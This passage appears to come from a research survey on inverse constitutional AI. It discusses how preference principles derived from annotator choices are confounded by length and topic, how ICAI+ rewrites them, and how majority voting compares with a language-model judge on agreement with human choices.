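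A principle's wording can add to the problem. One ICAI principle was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". In Chatbot Arena, it applied to 97.1% of pairs and was right in 57.1% of those. Few datasets could have an overly long response in nearly every pair, so the verifier was probably just picking the longer one. The word "overly" may well come from the prompt that asks for bad traits. Another principle, to select the response that "contains redundant information", was right only 39.7% of the time when it applied. Voters therefore tended to prefer longer responses but reject those with redundant information.

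Principles favouring verbose or redundant answers also appeared in three of the six constitutions for the original AlpacaEval choices, including the best-performing one. But when a different model tested "contains redundant information" on all 648 AlpacaEval pairs, the principle applied to only about 47 and matched the annotators' choice in fewer than half of those. Training a chatbot on the best-performing constitution would encourage padding that the annotators probably did not want.

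Confounding by topic has a similar effect. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The pairs suggest that annotators rejected these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the request. For example, one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. The principle "Select the response that does not mention sustainability" predicts these choices well but would be bad advice for a question about recycling.

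Vague principles, like vague descriptions, can score well because they leave the decision to the verifier. One example is to select a response that is accurate and complete, with neither "unnecessary wordiness" nor "insufficient detail", which amounts to "select the better response". GPT-4o agreed with 72.6% of the AlpacaEval choices without any principles, so a principle that lets it use its own judgment could outrank most specific ones, even though a reader would learn almost nothing from it about the annotators.

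### Rewriting principles and combining their votes

The vague example comes from *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), which points out that a constitution does not specify what to do when its principles conflict. ICAI leaves that decision to a language model judge, which can ignore a principle or fall back on its own preferences. The paper compares this judge with a majority vote in which each principle that applies to a pair counts once.

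They also refine the principles. Their version, ICAI+, tests each candidate on up to 100 pairs and discards weak ones early. If a candidate is right only slightly more often than chance (usually 55% to 65% of the time), a language model sees pairs on which it succeeded and failed, and rewrites it to be more general and less ambiguous. The table gives averages over three datasets and six models, on held-out pairs:

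| | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human choices, language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Agreement with human choices, majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Judge and majority vote make the same choice | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Two models cast the same vote for a principle | 72.2% | 73.0% |

The judge's gain of one point is within the margin of error. Majority voting improved more, which is better evidence that the principles had improved, because voting depends less on a judge's taste. In a separate test, rewritten principles also did significantly better than ones that had passed the filter unchanged.

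ICAI did poorly under majority voting largely because it overfit, since its agreement was 69.5% on the pairs used to choose the principles. In one run with DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, the median principle covered only about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%). The principles averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs and 59% on the test pairs.

Rewriting often adds an exception to a principle. Under one rewritten principle, the judge should prefer concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity", which is better than preferring them everywhere. Other principles become longer but no clearer. Under one of these, the judge should prefer accurate instructions unless correctness is the main concern, in which case it should prioritise accuracy.

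Other methods also use the recorded choices to correct their criteria. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) checks and revises criteria for individual pairs before compressing them into a small set. *C2* (2026) labels a set of criteria as misleading if it moves a judge away from the recorded choice, and trains a verifier to ignore such criteria.

Models can interpret the same principle differently, even when it is well written. When two models both labelled an ICAI principle as applying to a pair, they favoured the same response only 72.2% of the time. A single model gave the same vote 80.5% of the time when run again, so part of the disagreement between models is noise and part is a difference in interpretation.

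High agreement also does not identify a unique explanation. From the same PRISM data, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini produced constitutions that reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices. The DeepSeek constitution favoured answers that show understanding of the user's concern and stay in character, while the GPT-4o mini constitution favoured answers that invite the user to elaborate and give practical advice on cash flow. Principles this narrow can decide few pairs, so both scores probably depend a good deal on the judges' own preferences.
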